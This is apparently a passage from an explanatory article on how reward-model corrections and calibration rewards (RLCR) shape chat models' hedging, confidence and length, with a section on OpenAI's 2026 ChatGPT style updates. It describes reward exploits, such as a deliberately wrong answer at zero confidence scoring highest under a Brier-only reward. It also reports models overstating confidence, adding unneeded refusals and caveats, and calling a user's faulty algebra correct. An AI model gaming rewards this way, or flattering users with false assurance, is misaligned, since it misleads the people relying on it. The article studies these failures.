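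Suppose a corrected reward model scores answers without a hedge 0.2 points higher than hedged ones, and a developer trains two chat models against it with β = 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by e², or about 7.4. If the first model already omits hedges 99% of the time, training raises that share to 99.9%. If the second omits them 50% of the time, training raises its share to 88%. The benchmark result is the same for both because the benchmark contains no answers from either model after training.

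Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark but different starting models. In one, the correction succeeds; in another, quality improves but an unwanted habit grows. Quality falls in the other two, and a new habit also appears in one of them. Any score computed from the benchmark is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each of its answers, so adding more test answers can't solve the problem.

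Researchers can tell the four cases apart by optimising a chat model with the corrected reward, sampling new answers from it, and measuring both their quality and the habits that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this procedure is enough. The proof covers only the habits that researchers choose to measure, so a test that tracks length and flattery could still miss a change in confidence.

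One published correction for length bias estimates the average reward at each answer length and subtracts it. In a re-test on five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length across all questions from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same question, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In three of the five models, a preference for longer answers had become a preference for shorter ones. When the Allen Institute's reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the correction.

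Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. For five, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those findings come from their own re-tests, including one of a method from Fein and colleagues, whose paper shares authors with theirs. That method improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with one. Another 12 works report better answers after training but don't track enough other habits to rule out that one replaced another. The other 13 don't isolate or measure the effect on quality. None of the 30 shows that a correction removed one bias without strengthening another, and none measured the trained model's confidence. Most of the methods are therefore unproven, though they may still work.

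### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of penalising one habit and hoping that confidence stays the same, a developer can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

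R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows both incentives. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. Under an all-or-nothing correctness reward, it earns 0.60 on average whatever confidence it states.

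Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence averages −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions that rule out this exploit, and combining correctness with the Brier penalty meets them. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic loss used in next-token training would bring the exploit back, because the honest model would average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0.

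However, RLCR does not teach a model to abstain. An "I don't know" that counts as wrong earns at most 0, whereas a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%. RLCR therefore rewards the model for guessing and stating its low confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets. One comparison was with a separate classifier that they trained to predict whether an ordinary RLVR model's answers were right.

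| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary RLVR model stated close to 100% confidence in almost everything, since its expected calibration error (ECE) is practically equal to its error rate. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it more than halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still high.

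In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an MIT EECS article about the work, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for unfamiliar questions. But on HotpotQA itself, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right.

The reward improved calibration far more than an instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model that instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis of its uncertainty.

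The RLVR model also showed a readout failure. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence did no better than chance. With RLCR, stated confidence did nearly as well as the token probabilities. Reward may not have caused the failure, because the base model already stated about 93% confidence while getting 40% of answers right.

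According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidence after RLCR still clusters on a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that this clustering lasts throughout training. Fine-tuning the model before that training, with confidence targets based on how often its own sampled answers are right, improved all five calibration methods tested in the paper.

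### Calibration in longer answers

RLCR requires a way to check whether an answer is right. This is easy for a trivia question, but a reply in open-ended chat may mix a dozen factual claims with advice that nobody can mark right or wrong.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to long factual answers. Its model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, breaks its answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. An automatic checker compares the claims with evidence from web searches. When Liu and Wang simply added up a correctness reward and a Brier term for every claim, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

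The formula for RLCR helps explain why. Overstating confidence lowers the expected reward by (q − p)² per claim, where q is the stated confidence and p is the probability that the claim is right. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.16 points per claim by stating 100%. In this run, 84% of the claims were right, so stating 100% for all of them lost only about 0.03 points per claim compared with stating 84%. As accuracy improves, a model gains less from admitting doubt. Liu and Wang also point out that sampled answers contain different claims, so the differences in reward between them depend mostly on which claims are true and little on how well the stated confidence matches accuracy.

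Training the model for accuracy and calibrated confidence separately worked better than combining them in one reward. The first stage used DPO to train the model to prefer versions of its own answers in which only the confidence scores had been corrected. The second stage trained it for accuracy, with a reward that did not affect the confidence tokens. On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, the separate stages reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with at best 0.62 for the combined reward. Accuracy was about 84% with both methods.

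Calibration rewards can therefore carry over to longer answers, but the effect so far is modest and limited to claims that someone can check. These experiments don't cover advice, opinions or creative writing. They also train the confidence numbers a model gives rather than its wording, so a model that has learned to write "0.6" beside a claim may still state the claim flatly when nobody asks for a number.

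### OpenAI's three style updates

OpenAI changed the style of ChatGPT's default model several times in 2026. Three of the updates addressed the habits discussed here, and OpenAI announced them in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) and a short entry in its release notes.

| Update | What OpenAI described | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary refusals, caveats and disclaimers | Hallucination rate on high-stakes topics down 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without; on conversations users had flagged for errors, down 22.5% and 9.6% |
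| 5 May, GPT-5.5 Instant | Less verbosity and heavy formatting, fewer unnecessary follow-up questions | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts; 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult flagged conversations |
| 28 May, GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers | No figures |

OpenAI gave figures only for factual errors, not for length, formatting, caveats or follow-up questions, so outsiders can't tell how much the style changed. It promised shorter answers again 23 days after the May release, which suggests that the first attempt had not gone far enough.

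The accuracy results are the opposite of those in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, where shorter answers came with more errors. A developer can evidently reduce length and errors together, although these updates changed much more than style. The May figures may also overstate the new model's improvement, because they count false claims rather than measure the share of claims that are false. If an answer makes 20 claims instead of 30 and a tenth are wrong in both cases, the number of false claims drops by a third without any gain in reliability. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims the answers contained.

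The example answers that OpenAI published in March don't all fit the description. When asked why someone can't find love in San Francisco, the old model gave six numbered points and the new one gave nine. Apart from its poem, the new model's three answers all ended with an offer or a request for more details. OpenAI announced a change to such endings two weeks later.

None of the three announcements reports calibration or how often the models hedge when they are wrong. Fewer caveats could mean fewer pointless disclaimers, fewer useful warnings of doubt, or both. One of OpenAI's own examples from May shows why the difference matters. A user uploads algebra that contains a mistake and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.3 Instant calls it "clean and correct", then identifies a problem but ends with a false conclusion. GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and solves the equation, but it also starts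 by telling the user the work is correct.
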